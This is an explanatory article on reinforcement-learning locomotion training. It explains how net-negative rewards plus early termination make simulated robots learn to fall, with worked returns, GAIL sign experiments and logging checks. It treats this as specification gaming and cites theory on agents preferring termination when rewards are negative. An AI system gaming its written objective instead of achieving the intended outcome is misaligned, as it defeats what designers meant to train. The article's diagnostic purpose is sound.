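# Early termination in locomotion training: why net-negative rewards teach simulated robots to fall, and what the fixes change

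## How a walking policy is rewarded and when its episode ends

Early termination means ending a training trial as soon as it fails. For a simulated legged robot, failure usually means a fall. Many walking controllers are now trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher totals. The designer can tell the program what to aim for only through these rewards and the rules for starting and ending a trial. If the rewards are mostly negative, as they can easily be early in training, ending the trial stops the losses, so training can teach the robot to fall.

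The controller is a *policy*, a function (nearly always a neural network) that takes in what the robot senses and outputs an action. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained one for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Their policy receives the velocity of the robot's body, the direction of gravity, the position and velocity of each joint, the commanded velocity, its own previous action and 108 readings of the ground height nearby. Every 0.02 seconds, it outputs a target position for each joint, and a conventional motor controller turns the targets into torques. One such cycle is a *step*. With 4,096 copies of the robot running at once on a single graphics card, training took under twenty minutes.

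### Return and the discount factor

After every step the simulation computes a *reward*, which is a single number. Training aims at the highest *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A constant reward *c* on every step for ever would add up to *c*/(1 − γ), which is 100*c* for γ = 0.99, the value in Rudin and colleagues' set-up. This gives the usual rule of thumb that a policy trained with γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. For γ = 0.99 that is a hundred steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) uses the same conversion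 to equate γ = 0.98 at 50 steps a second with roughly one second.

Rewards beyond the two-second mark still count, but progressively less. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away, at the end of a 20-second episode, counts for less than a twenty-thousandth. Rewards in the next few seconds therefore determine almost entirely whether the policy learns to fall or stay upright, and even a long stretch of good walking later on has little effect.

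### A real reward function

The reward on each step is normally a weighted sum of several measurable quantities, called *reward terms*. The designer chooses the terms and their weights. In LeggedGym-Ex, a package derived from Rudin and colleagues' software, a loop multiplies each term by its weight and adds the product to a running total. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms.

| Reward term | Formula | Weight |
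|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | $\phi(v^*_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 |
| Angular velocity tracking | $\phi(\omega^*_z - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 |
| Feet air time | $\sum_f (t_{\text{air},f} - 0.5)$ | 2 |
| Vertical velocity of the body | $-v_z^2$ | 4 |
| Roll and pitch velocity of the body | $-\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Joint motion (acceleration and velocity) | $-\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2 - \lVert\dot q\rVert^2$ | 0.001 |
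| Joint torques | $-\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | 0.00002 |
| Action rate (change in joint targets) | $-\lVert\dot q^*\rVert^2$ | 0.25 |
| Collisions | $-n_{\text{collision}}$ | 0.001 |

An asterisk marks a commanded or target value, and $\phi(x) = \exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/0.25)$. Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the time step, so the figures in the table are effectively rates per second. This scales the total without changing its sign.

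The first two terms reward the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speed. The function φ equals 1 when the error is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. A robot that misses its commanded speed by half a metre per second receives 0.37 of the available reward, and one that stands still under a command of one metre per second receives about 0.02. The last six terms penalise bouncing, rocking, jerky motion, high torque and collisions with the terrain, partly to make the gait look better and partly because a real robot has to withstand it.

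The air-time term encourages longer steps and can be positive or negative. According to *Case Study*, a walkthrough of the code, it applies only when a foot touches down. Landing after 0.7 seconds in the air adds to the reward, and landing after 0.3 seconds subtracts from it. Policies shuffle early in training, so the term acts as a seventh penalty at that stage.

The two tracking terms together add at most 1.5 per second to the reward, but the penalties on speed, acceleration and torque grow with the square of the quantity, and the formula sets no upper limit on them. With the published weights, a body moving up or down at half a metre per second is penalized 1 per second, which cancels the reward for perfect linear tracking. A single joint accelerating at 40 radians per second squared is penalized 1.6 per second, more than the maximum from both tracking terms combined. An untrained network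 outputs nearly random joint targets, so it incurs large penalties and gets very little tracking reward.

### Why a fall ends the episode

An *episode* is a run from one reset of the simulation to the next. Designers differ over what counts as a fall. Rudin and colleagues treat contact between the ground and a knee or shank as a collision, but contact with the robot's base, its trunk, as a crash that triggers a reset. In the running task in *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a framework for simulated animal bodies, the episode fails when the torso drops below 3 centimetres or tilts more than 60 degrees from vertical. Some standard test problems have no such rule. Reda, Tao and van de Panne point out in *Learning to Locomote* (2020) that the two-legged runner HalfCheetah always continues until its time limit, whereas the Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid tasks also end when the character falls.

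*DeepMimic* (2018), a system for training simulated characters to copy reference motions, ends an episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground. The main argument for ending the episode, instead of letting the character try to get up, is that an untrained character falls almost at once, so most of the early data would otherwise show it struggling on the floor. The network would then use much of its capacity to model states that do not lead to useful behaviour.

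When a fall ends an episode early in *DeepMimic*, the character receives zero reward for the rest of that episode, which further discourages falling. This works only if the rewards are mostly positive, because zero penalizes a policy only if it would otherwise have earned more.

The return after an episode ends is zero because no more rewards follow. Pardo and colleagues describe the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward. The reward for the step on which the robot falls still counts, though. According to *Case Study*, each step in Rudin and colleagues' code first checks whether the robot has fallen or time has run out, then computes the reward, then resets the robot.

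### Terminations, time-outs and bootstrapping

Episodes also end when they reach a time limit. Rudin and colleagues set it at 20 seconds so that the robots keep encountering new terrain. From here on, a *termination* is an end caused by failure, and a *time-out* is an end caused by the time limit. The simulator resets the robot to its starting position in both cases, but the learning algorithm has to treat them differently because of how it estimates returns.

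Each robot in Rudin and colleagues' main training run contributes only 24 steps, about half a second, between one update of the policy and the next. That falls well short of the two seconds that matter under γ = 0.99. A second neural network, the *critic*, fills the gap. It learns to estimate the return from any state, and the algorithm uses its estimate in place of the rewards that would have followed the cut-off point. This substitution is *bootstrapping*. The critic's own training works by comparison with a target value *y*, which combines the reward *r* just received with the critic's estimate $\hat v(s')$ for the next state:

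$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-out} \end{cases}$$

This is the simplest, one-step form. Rudin and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which blends estimates over several steps but treats the final state the same way.

The first line of the equation treats a failure as entry into the absorbing state, where the future value is zero. The second line applies at a time-out and keeps the estimate of future reward, because a robot that was walking well at 20 seconds would have gone on walking. The robot's posture did not cause the time-out, and the critic cannot predict it because Rudin and colleagues leave the elapsed time out of its inputs. If the code used zero there too, the critic would be trained on contradictory targets for the same posture, usually $r + \gamma\hat v(s')$ but only $r$ at a time-out.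 Its estimate would settle somewhere between the two, which is too low for a robot with positive rewards and too high for one with negative rewards. Rudin and colleagues avoid this by adding the critic's estimate to the reward at each time-out, which measurably improved their results.

Much software got this wrong for years. Gym, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, used to send one main signal, "done", for both kinds of ending, and put the cause in a side field that many programmers overlooked. In July 2022 its maintainers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Version 0.26 of Gym and all versions of its successor, Gymnasium, send two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and time-outs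 fall under "truncated". In the corrected code in Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, only "terminated" switches off the critic's estimate. The experiments in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follow the same rule as standard practice.

In some tasks the time limit is part of the problem, and it is correct to set the value of future rewards to zero when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper on such a task and included the remaining time among its inputs. It learned to leap forward at the last moment and topple over. The fall didn't reduce its total reward because nothing after the limit counted.

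### Zero is better than a negative future

The difficulty comes from combining the weighted sum with the termination rule. If the penalties exceed the positive terms on a typical step, the reward is *net-negative*, and every further step that the robot stays on its feet lowers the return. A fall ends the episode and replaces all those future losses with zero. With γ = 0.99, a policy that loses 0.02 per step faces a return of −2 if it keeps going and about 0 if it falls now, leaving aside the reward on the falling step itself. Because falling gives the higher return, a correctly working algorithm makes the actions that led to the fall more likely.

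In a task that never ended, adding the same constant to every reward would raise every return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. When a fall can end the episode, a robot receives the constant only while it is still standing. The level of the reward, including whether it is above or below zero, then matters as well as the differences between actions. A designer who thinks of the penalties as minor corrections to the robot's style may not notice that together they also penalize staying upright.

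*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) trains a two-legged robot on a sum of imitation rewards and penalties for torque and abrupt actions, and ends each episode when the head or torso touches the ground. It adds a survival reward, partly to keep the robot from learning to end episodes early at the beginning of training.

Learning to fall in this way is a case of *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the outcome the designer intended. In one of their examples, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they count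 the training environment as part of the specification along with the reward. That wider definition fits the falling robot because its behaviour depends on both the weighted sum and the termination rule. Without the termination rule, falling would not stop the penalties, and if the sum were positive, falling would cut off further reward.

Their diagnosis fits some cases better than others, though. If even the best possible gait has a negative return, falling at once can be optimal under the objective as written, and a better algorithm would only learn to fall sooner. Often a competent gait would earn a positive return, and falling is only better than the stumbling that the policy can manage so far. Walking then scores highest under the written objective, as the designer intended, but a policy that has learned to fall within half a second gets almost no experience of walking, so it has little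 chance to learn this.

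## Calculating when falling pays more than staying up

Falling gives the robot a higher return than staying up whenever the discounted sum of the rewards still to come is below zero. A designer can check for this on paper from the reward weights, the discount factor and a guess at how the robot will move early in training.

### A constant loss on every step

Suppose that a robot loses a fixed amount *c* on every step while it is upright. If it falls on step *k*, it takes *k* losses and then nothing, so the return from the start of the episode is

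$$G_{\text{fall}} = -c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) = -c\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

If it never falls, the losses go on and the return is

$$G_{\text{stay}} = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The 20-second time limit does not shorten this sum, because the algorithm bootstraps at a time-out. The gain from falling is the difference between the two returns:

$$G_{\text{fall}} - G_{\text{stay}} = \frac{c\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

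This is positive for every loss *c* above zero and every *k*, so falling yields a higher return than staying up, and the earliest fall yields the highest return.

With a loss of *c* = 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 25 steps, or half a second, gets a return of about −11.1, while one that stays up gets about −50. Without discounting, falling gives −12.5 and staying up for all 1,000 steps of a 20-second episode gives −500. A smaller loss per step shrinks all four numbers by the same factor, so falling still gives the higher return.

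Real rewards vary from step to step, so in general falling gives a higher return than staying up when the expected return from carrying on, which the critic estimates, is negative. A large enough one-off penalty for falling can reverse this, and a later section gives the size required.

### What a lower discount factor changes

When the robot loses the same amount at every step, the discount factor affects how much return it gains by falling, but not whether it gains. Every row of the table uses *c* = 0.5 and a fall after 25 steps.

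| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Return if it falls | Return if it stays up | Gain from falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | −4.6 | −5.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | −7.2 | −10.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | −11.1 | −50.0 | 38.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | −12.4 | −500.0 | 487.6 |

With γ = 0.9, the first 25 steps account for 93 per cent of the total discounted loss, so falling at that point avoids very little of it. With γ = 0.999, they account for about 2 per cent.

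A lower γ can change the answer when the losses come first and the gains later, as they do for a robot that has to regain its balance before it can walk. Suppose that it loses *c* per step for *m* steps and then gains *c* on every step after that. Its return is

$$G = c\,\frac{2\gamma^m - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive only if $\gamma^m$ is above one half. With γ = 0.99 the robot can afford 68 steps of losses, or about 1.4 seconds. With γ = 0.98 it can afford 34 steps, and with γ = 0.95 only 13, about a quarter of a second. If the recovery takes longer than that, falling at once gives the higher return, even though all the later steps would have been profitable.

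Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the objective as the undiscounted total reward. They use γ only to reduce noise in training, and they accept that this drops the effects of an action beyond about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Discounting can therefore make an immediate fall score higher than walking, even when walking gives the higher total. Suppose a robot loses 0.5 per step for 100 steps and then gains 0.5 per step for 900. Its undiscounted total is +400, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted return at the start is about −13, so the algorithm favours an immediate fall.

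### The reward of an untrained policy

With the weights that Rudin and colleagues published, an untrained policy's total reward can easily be negative. The table compares two robots. One misses its commanded speed by 1 metre per second and its commanded turning rate by 1 radian per second, while its body bounces at 0.5 metres per second and rocks at 2 radians per second. The other stands still when commanded to move forward at 1 metre per second without turning.

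| Reward per second | Flailing robot | Standing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | +0.018 | +0.018 |
| Angular velocity tracking | +0.009 | +0.500 |
| Vertical velocity of the body | −1.000 | 0 |
| Roll and pitch velocity of the body | −0.200 | 0 |
| Total | −1.17 | +0.52 |

At 50 steps a second, the flailing robot loses about 0.023 per step. With γ = 0.99, its return is about −2.3 if it keeps flailing and −0.5 if it falls after half a second. The standing robot gains about 0.010 per step, for a return of about +1.0, so falling would lower its return.

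These totals leave out the joint penalties, which would lower the flailing robot's total further. The penalty of 1.6 a second for a single sharply accelerating joint would bring it to −2.77. The standing robot needs some torque to hold itself up, but twelve joints at 20 newton-metres each would add a penalty of only about 0.1 a second.

Nearly all of the standing robot's reward comes from the turning term, which pays the full 0.5 because the commanded turn rate is zero and the robot is not turning. If the command also included a turn of 1 radian per second, the standing robot would receive only about 0.03 a second in total, and the torque penalty alone could push that below zero.

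Designers still use rewards of this form. *PROOF* (2026), a method for making legged robots cope with unfamiliar conditions, trains them on a weighted sum with the same tracking function, including the constant of 0.25. Its episodes also have the same limit of 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second.

### The best possible policy, or only the best so far

Falling is the best policy overall only if every alternative, including standing still, has a negative return. Rudin and colleagues' weights do not meet this condition under the forward command in the table, because standing still earns +0.52 a second.

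Changing one reward weight can make falling the best option for some commands. Suppose a designer raises the weight on vertical velocity from 4 to 20 to reduce bouncing, and the robot's best gait has a root-mean-square vertical speed of 0.3 metres per second. That gait now loses 1.8 a second for bouncing, more than the 1.5 that perfect tracking can earn. Under a plain forward command, the robot would do best to stand still. Under the command to walk and turn together, standing earns about 0.03 a second, and the torque penalty cancels that if standing takes roughly 11 newton-metres in each of twelve joints. If it takes more, falling is the best option. Since the command is one of the policy's inputs, training could in principle produce a robot that stands under some commands and drops to the ground under others.

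A more capable learner would not avoid this outcome. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected return. They define death as the end of all observations and actions, and show that it is worth the same to this agent as entering an absorbing state with zero reward, which is how the learning algorithm treats a fallen robot. If all rewards are zero or above and some other action offers a positive return, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

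Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, because the reward after death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, by building agents that would shut themselves down once they became competent enough to do so, but they add that a self-destructive agent would also be a safety risk.

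They also study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has to learn about its environment from experience. AIXI can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it lowers its estimate of the chance of dying, and on its actual path that estimate tends to zero whatever the true chance is. A learning algorithm trained in simulation gets much better information about failure, because every fall gives the critic an example in which no reward follows, and thousands of robots fall in the first moments of training.

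Unlike Martin and colleagues' ideal agent, the flailing robot has not yet found the behaviour that would earn a positive return. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO compare an action with what the current policy does on average from the same state, not with the best that the robot could eventually do. The difference is the action's *advantage*, which Rudin and colleagues' software estimates using Schulman and colleagues' method. An update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

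The flailing robot's return is about −2.3 if it carries on and about −0.02 if it ends the episode now by falling, so the advantage of falling is about +2.3. Reducing the bounce from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second for a single step would raise the return by 0.007. Even a permanent reduction would add only about 0.7, less than a third as much as falling.

An untrained robot is unlikely to stay up for long. If it would have fallen half a second later anyway, the advantage of falling now is about +0.5. This advantage rises towards +2.3 as the policy gets better at balancing but not at walking. Early progress in balance can therefore strengthen the incentive to fall, until the policy also learns to move smoothly enough to make the total reward positive.

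Schulman and colleagues warned about the problem in 2015, in the same paper that introduced their advantage estimator. They trained a simulated biped and a simulated quadruped to run, with these rewards on each step:

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Biped running | $v - 10^{-5}\lVert u\rVert^2 - 10^{-5}\lVert f\rVert^2 + 0.2$ |
| Quadruped running | $v - 10^{-6}\lVert u\rVert^2 - 10^{-3}\lVert f\rVert^2 + 0.05$ |
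| Biped getting up | $-(h - 1.5)^2 - 10^{-5}\lVert u\rVert^2$ |

Here *v* is forward speed, *u* the joint torques, *f* the impact forces and *h* the head height. In the running tasks, the episode ends if the centre of mass drops below 0.8 metres for the biped or 0.2 metres for the quadruped. Schulman and colleagues explain that the constants 0.2 and 0.05 encourage longer episodes, because without them the squared penalties might lead to a policy that ends each episode as quickly as possible.

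For a biped that makes no forward progress, the constant 0.2 offsets the penalties until the squared torques and impact forces add up to 20,000. Over a full episode of 2,000 steps, it adds 400 to the total reward. The getting-up task has no such constant, although its reward is never positive. The robot starts on its back and the fall rule does not apply, so it can stop the losses only by raising its head to the target height.

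Schulman and colleagues present the constants as a precaution. Their experiments vary γ and the estimator's settings but not the constants, so the experiments do not measure how often training would have failed without them. Later designers have continued to add such constants. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trains a robot to fall softly and come to rest in a chosen pose, adds a constant positive reward so that training starts with positive totals. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), the total for a step can be as low as −50, and the design relies on a separate deduction of 4 for a fall.

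### Experiments on the sign of the reward

The sign of the total locomotion reward changes with the robot's behaviour, so its effect is hard to isolate. Research on imitation learning offers cleaner evidence. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the reward is computed from the output of a second network, the *discriminator*, rather than written by hand. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs *D*, the estimated probability that they came from an expert's demonstrations rather than from the learner. The learner receives a higher reward the more its behaviour looks like the expert's.

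Programmers have used two formulas for that reward, −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, and log *D*, which is never positive. Both rise as *D* rises, so both give a higher reward to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. But the first formula favors continuing the episode, while the second favors ending it.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that, because the usual software gives zero reward after an episode ends, the positive formula rewards survival and the negative one penalises every step. To show how strong the effect is, they froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every state and action. The learner then received the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. On the one-legged Hopper task, it still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score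 and better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly on the expert's actions. Part of the score is a bonus that Hopper itself gives for staying up, so the result is evidence that the robot learned not to fall, but only weak evidence that it learned to hop.

A positive reward hurts training when the goal is to finish a task. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible, or to push one block up against another. With the positive formula, the arm completely failed to reproduce the behaviour shown in 600 human demonstrations.

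*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows why delay can earn a learner much more reward. Suppose the learner earns *R* whenever it takes the expert's action and nothing otherwise. On the last step, it can take the expert's action, earn *R* and end the episode. Or it can do something else, return to the same point and collect *R* on every second step from then on, which is worth γ*R*/(1 − γ²). The second option is better for any γ above 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 50 times as much.

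Jena and colleagues then ran both formulas in five small grid worlds. In two, the episode can end early only if the learner reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure. One of these three has four doors of different colours, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In another, the learner has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue one ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. The last has a goal and some lava, and touching either ends the episode. As in Kostrikov and colleagues' test, some runs replaced the discriminator's output with a constant 0.5, which gives a reward of +0.69 or −0.69 on every step, depending on the formula. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in success.

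| Reward | Reach the goal | Key, door, goal | Red door of four | Red door, then blue | Goal, avoiding lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, never negative | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, never positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

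With learned positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit. With a constant negative reward, the learner solved the simplest world perfectly without any information about the task, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. In the world with four doors, it went to the nearest one. Jena and colleagues give its success rate there as 25 per cent in their discussion, which matches chance, and 38 per cent in their table. Each figure in the table comes from 60 episodes over three training runs, so small differences mean little. The result for the two-door world is clearer, because the learner never completed the task of opening the red door first.

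The four-door result most closely resembles the case of a falling robot. The learner took whichever ending it could reach soonest, and for an untrained legged robot that is a fall.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for programs that learn from people, reduces the problem to three states. From the first state, every action leads to the second. From the second, one action leads back to the first and the other ends the episode, which otherwise lasts ten steps. In one version, EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the best policy moves back and forth until the limit. In the other, EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so the best policy ends the episode at the first opportunity.

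Freire and colleagues trained three published implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal expert, running each for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random choice on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. They attribute the difference to the sign of the learned rewards, which favoured survival in the first two and termination in the third. Testing on only one of the two tasks would have made some of these implementations appear to imitate the expert perfectly.

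A program that learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of clips did no better. It compared clips of equal length and ignored early endings. In these tasks, all such clips have the same total reward, so the comparisons carried no information and the program kept its random initial reward. Its results varied between runs, from expert level to random.

The reward log *D* − log(1 − *D*) can be positive or negative. It had or tied for the highest success rate in all five of Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, but Kostrikov and colleagues report that it often leads learners to end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily distinguish a clumsy learner from an expert, so *D* is low and the reward is negative on most steps. At *D* = 0.1, for example, it is −2.2.

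The two findings are compatible. Jena and colleagues argue for the formula by assuming an ideal discriminator that already gives +*R* for every expert action and −*R* for every other. Imitating the expert then has a higher return than any early exit, but the argument does not cover the period before the learner can imitate anything. Their expert also needed only about ten steps per episode, so a beginner could probably find the right sequence by chance more easily than an untrained robot could find a gait. Of all these cases, the reward that can take either sign is the most like a hand-written locomotion reward, because good behaviour earns a positive total but the learner begins where the total is negative.

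Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of leaving it at zero. This worked on their robot-arm tasks, where the positive formula alone had failed. Jena and colleagues' version of it succeeded in only 26 per cent of episodes in the four-door world. They argue that a single learned value for the end of an episode cannot distinguish the right door from the wrong ones.

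### Tasks in which an early end means success

Negative rewards make sense when the robot should finish quickly. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated jet aircraft from a judge's choices between pairs of flights. Such choices do not determine whether rewards should be positive or negative, because adding the same amount to every flight's estimated total leaves the preferences unchanged. Bewley and colleagues therefore set the sign themselves. For landing, where the end of an episode generally means success, they made all rewards negative so that the aircraft would not delay touching down. For two fixed-length pursuit tasks, they used positive rewards, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

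Walking to a destination is a mixed case, because an episode can end in either success or failure. *LEAP* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to find its way to a goal, with a constant penalty for time and a separate penalty for falling. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, falls, runs out of time or leaves the terrain. The robot also receives a reward for progress, which adds up to at most 1 over a successful episode. Removing the time penalty made no measurable difference to the learned policy. A constant penalty can therefore be harmless, and even unnecessary, when other reward terms already distinguish good endings from bad ones.

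*Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) also deducts a constant on each step so that the robot finishes sooner. It gives 400 for reaching the goal and deducts 40 for running out of time, 50 for getting stuck and 10 for touching an obstacle with the body. On these figures alone, a robot with no chance of success loses least by bumping into something. If it would otherwise run out of time, carrying on is better only when its chance *p* of reaching the goal satisfies

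$$400p - 40(1-p) > -10$$

which means a chance above about 7 per cent. The calculation ignores discounting, the charge per step and the rewards for moving towards the goal. A trained robot should clear that threshold easily, but an untrained one might not.

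## Recognising the problem in a training run

A robot that has learned to fall is hard to tell from one that hasn't learned anything yet, because both fall within a second. Training logs can show the difference, though some default plots hide it. Checking the logs first makes sense because new training runs are needed only if the logs don't show the cause.

### Episode length beside return

The first check is to plot mean episode length beside mean return. If the penalties are causing the falls, length drops while return climbs towards zero from below, so the return curve alone looks like progress. Gymnasium has a standard wrapper that keeps both for the last 100 episodes, and nnx-ppo, a PPO library, logs both when it evaluates a policy.

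The flailing robot from the previous section loses about 0.023 per step before joint penalties. Its undiscounted return is −1.2 if it falls after 50 steps, −0.6 after 25 and −0.3 after 12. It can't fall much sooner than that, because a trunk in free fall takes about a quarter of a second, or 12 steps, to drop 0.3 metres. So the return levels off just below zero, and the episode length settles at 12 steps or slightly more.

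In a healthy run, the return can get worse at first while episodes get longer. If the same robot learns to balance before it learns to move smoothly, it might survive 200 steps at the same loss per step, for a return of −4.6. A designer who watches only the return might stop the run just as it starts to work.

Average episode length can be misleadingly short early in training. Most software averages only finished episodes, and with a 1,000-step limit, every episode that finishes before each robot has taken 1,000 steps (about 42 updates in Rudin and colleagues' set-up) ends in a fall, unless the software staggers the robots' starting times. Harder terrain can also lower the return of a policy that is improving, so Rudin and colleagues switched off their terrain curriculum before comparing total rewards.

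Counts of falls are also useful, but they can be wrong. Kyu3224, a user of NVIDIA's robot-training framework Isaac Lab, described one error in *Termination Overcounting Caused by Missing Log Buffer Reset in manager_based_rl_env.py*. In a test with 200 robots and seven steps per update, one robot fell, on the second step. The log repeated that count on the next five steps, so the average was 0.857 falls per step instead of 0.143. Episode length gives a rough check. If 4,096 robots have a mean episode length of 25 steps, about 164 of them should reset on each step, and a very different number in the log is probably wrong.

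### Dividing each term by the time survived

Most packages also plot each reward term separately, and these plots can make a falling robot look smooth and efficient. According to LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the software adds up each term over an episode, averages the sums over the robots that are resetting, and divides by the maximum episode length in seconds (20 by default), however long the robots lasted.

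Suppose a robot loses 1 per second to the torque penalty. The log shows −1 if it survives for 20 seconds and −0.025 if it falls after half a second. The penalty seems to have shrunk by a factor of 40, but the robot is using just as much torque. Multiplying the logged value by the maximum episode length and dividing by the mean episode length recovers the loss per second survived.

When long and short episodes end together, there are two reasonable ways to average the reward per second. Suppose ten robots reset at once. One survived for 20 seconds and lost 0.2 a second, and nine fell after half a second and lost 2 a second. The log shows −0.065. Dividing the total reward by the total time survived gives −0.53 a second, which is the average over all the seconds survived. Dividing each robot's reward by its own time and then averaging gives −1.82 a second, which is the average over robots and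 is closer to the rate for most of them.

Isaac Lab's predecessor, Isaac Orbit, also takes its maximum episode length in seconds as a constant from the configuration file, so any log that divides by that constant has the same bias. The framework mjlab is organised much like Isaac Lab, and its documentation page *Rewards* describes the sums as "divided by the episode duration", which could mean the actual duration or the maximum.

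A designer can quickly test whether a given version of Isaac Lab or mjlab divides logged rewards by the time survived or by the maximum episode length. The test is to add a reward term that equals 1 on every step and give it a weight of 0.01, which is too small to affect training. If the software divides by the time survived, the logged value is 0.01 regardless of episode length. If it divides by a 20-second maximum, the logged value is 0.00025 when episodes last half a second.

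A cleaner option is to log the quantities outside the reward, as mjlab's *Metrics* describes, so that they carry no weight and don't influence training. mjlab divides each robot's sum by that robot's step count, so early falls count fully in the average. It can also report only the last step's value, which suits a yes-or-no question such as whether the robot was still standing.

LeggedGym-Ex suggests a routine that prints each reward term's weight and its current mean across all robots. These means don't depend on episode length. However, the routine calls each reward function a second time, and the air-time function advances a timer on every call, so each printout adds 0.02 seconds to the recorded air time of every raised foot. Printing once every hundred steps does little harm, but printing on every step would badly distort the air-time term.

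The most important number is the sum of all weighted reward terms per step survived, before any clipping at zero. If it is negative for the current policy, the robot has a reason to fall. This average doesn't show how long the robot lasted, so it only makes sense alongside the episode length. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of another training framework, warns that a reward divided by episode length is "hard to read as real performance" and recommends the plain success rate.

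### Scoring a fall, a stand and a rough walk by hand

The logs record only what the policy currently does. To find out which behaviour the reward favours, the designer can script an immediate fall, a steady stand and a rough walk, run each from the same starting posture, and compare their discounted returns.

If the actions are joint targets, a stand, a fall and a walk can all be produced without a trained policy. Holding the default posture gives a stand, folding the legs gives a fall, and a crude repeating leg pattern or an early saved policy gives a walk. The random pushes that many set-ups apply should be turned off. With γ = 0.99, a run of 500 steps is long enough, because later rewards are discounted to less than 1 per cent of their full value.

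The worked example in the table uses Rudin and colleagues' weights and a command to move forward at 1 metre per second without turning. The rough walk moves at half the commanded speed, turns at 0.3 radians per second, bounces at 0.2 metres per second and rocks at 1 radian per second. Each of its twelve joints accelerates at 10 radians per second squared. Every behaviour except the free drop uses 20 newton-metres of torque in each joint. The figures leave out joint speed, action rate and air time.

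| Behaviour | Reward per second | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +0.42 | +0.8 |
| Lowering the trunk to the ground at 0.5 m/s | −0.58 for 0.6 s | −0.3 |
| Rough walk | −0.79 | −1.6 |
| Dropping freely by about 0.3 m | falls steeply over 0.24 s | −1.7 |

The earlier calculations left out the penalties for the fall itself. A robot that drops freely builds up so much vertical speed that it scores slightly below one that walks badly for ever, even before counting the penalty for joint acceleration. Lowering the trunk gently avoids most of the vertical-speed penalty and scores well above walking badly. A designer who tested only the free drop would conclude that this reward discourages falling, but training could still find the gentler version.

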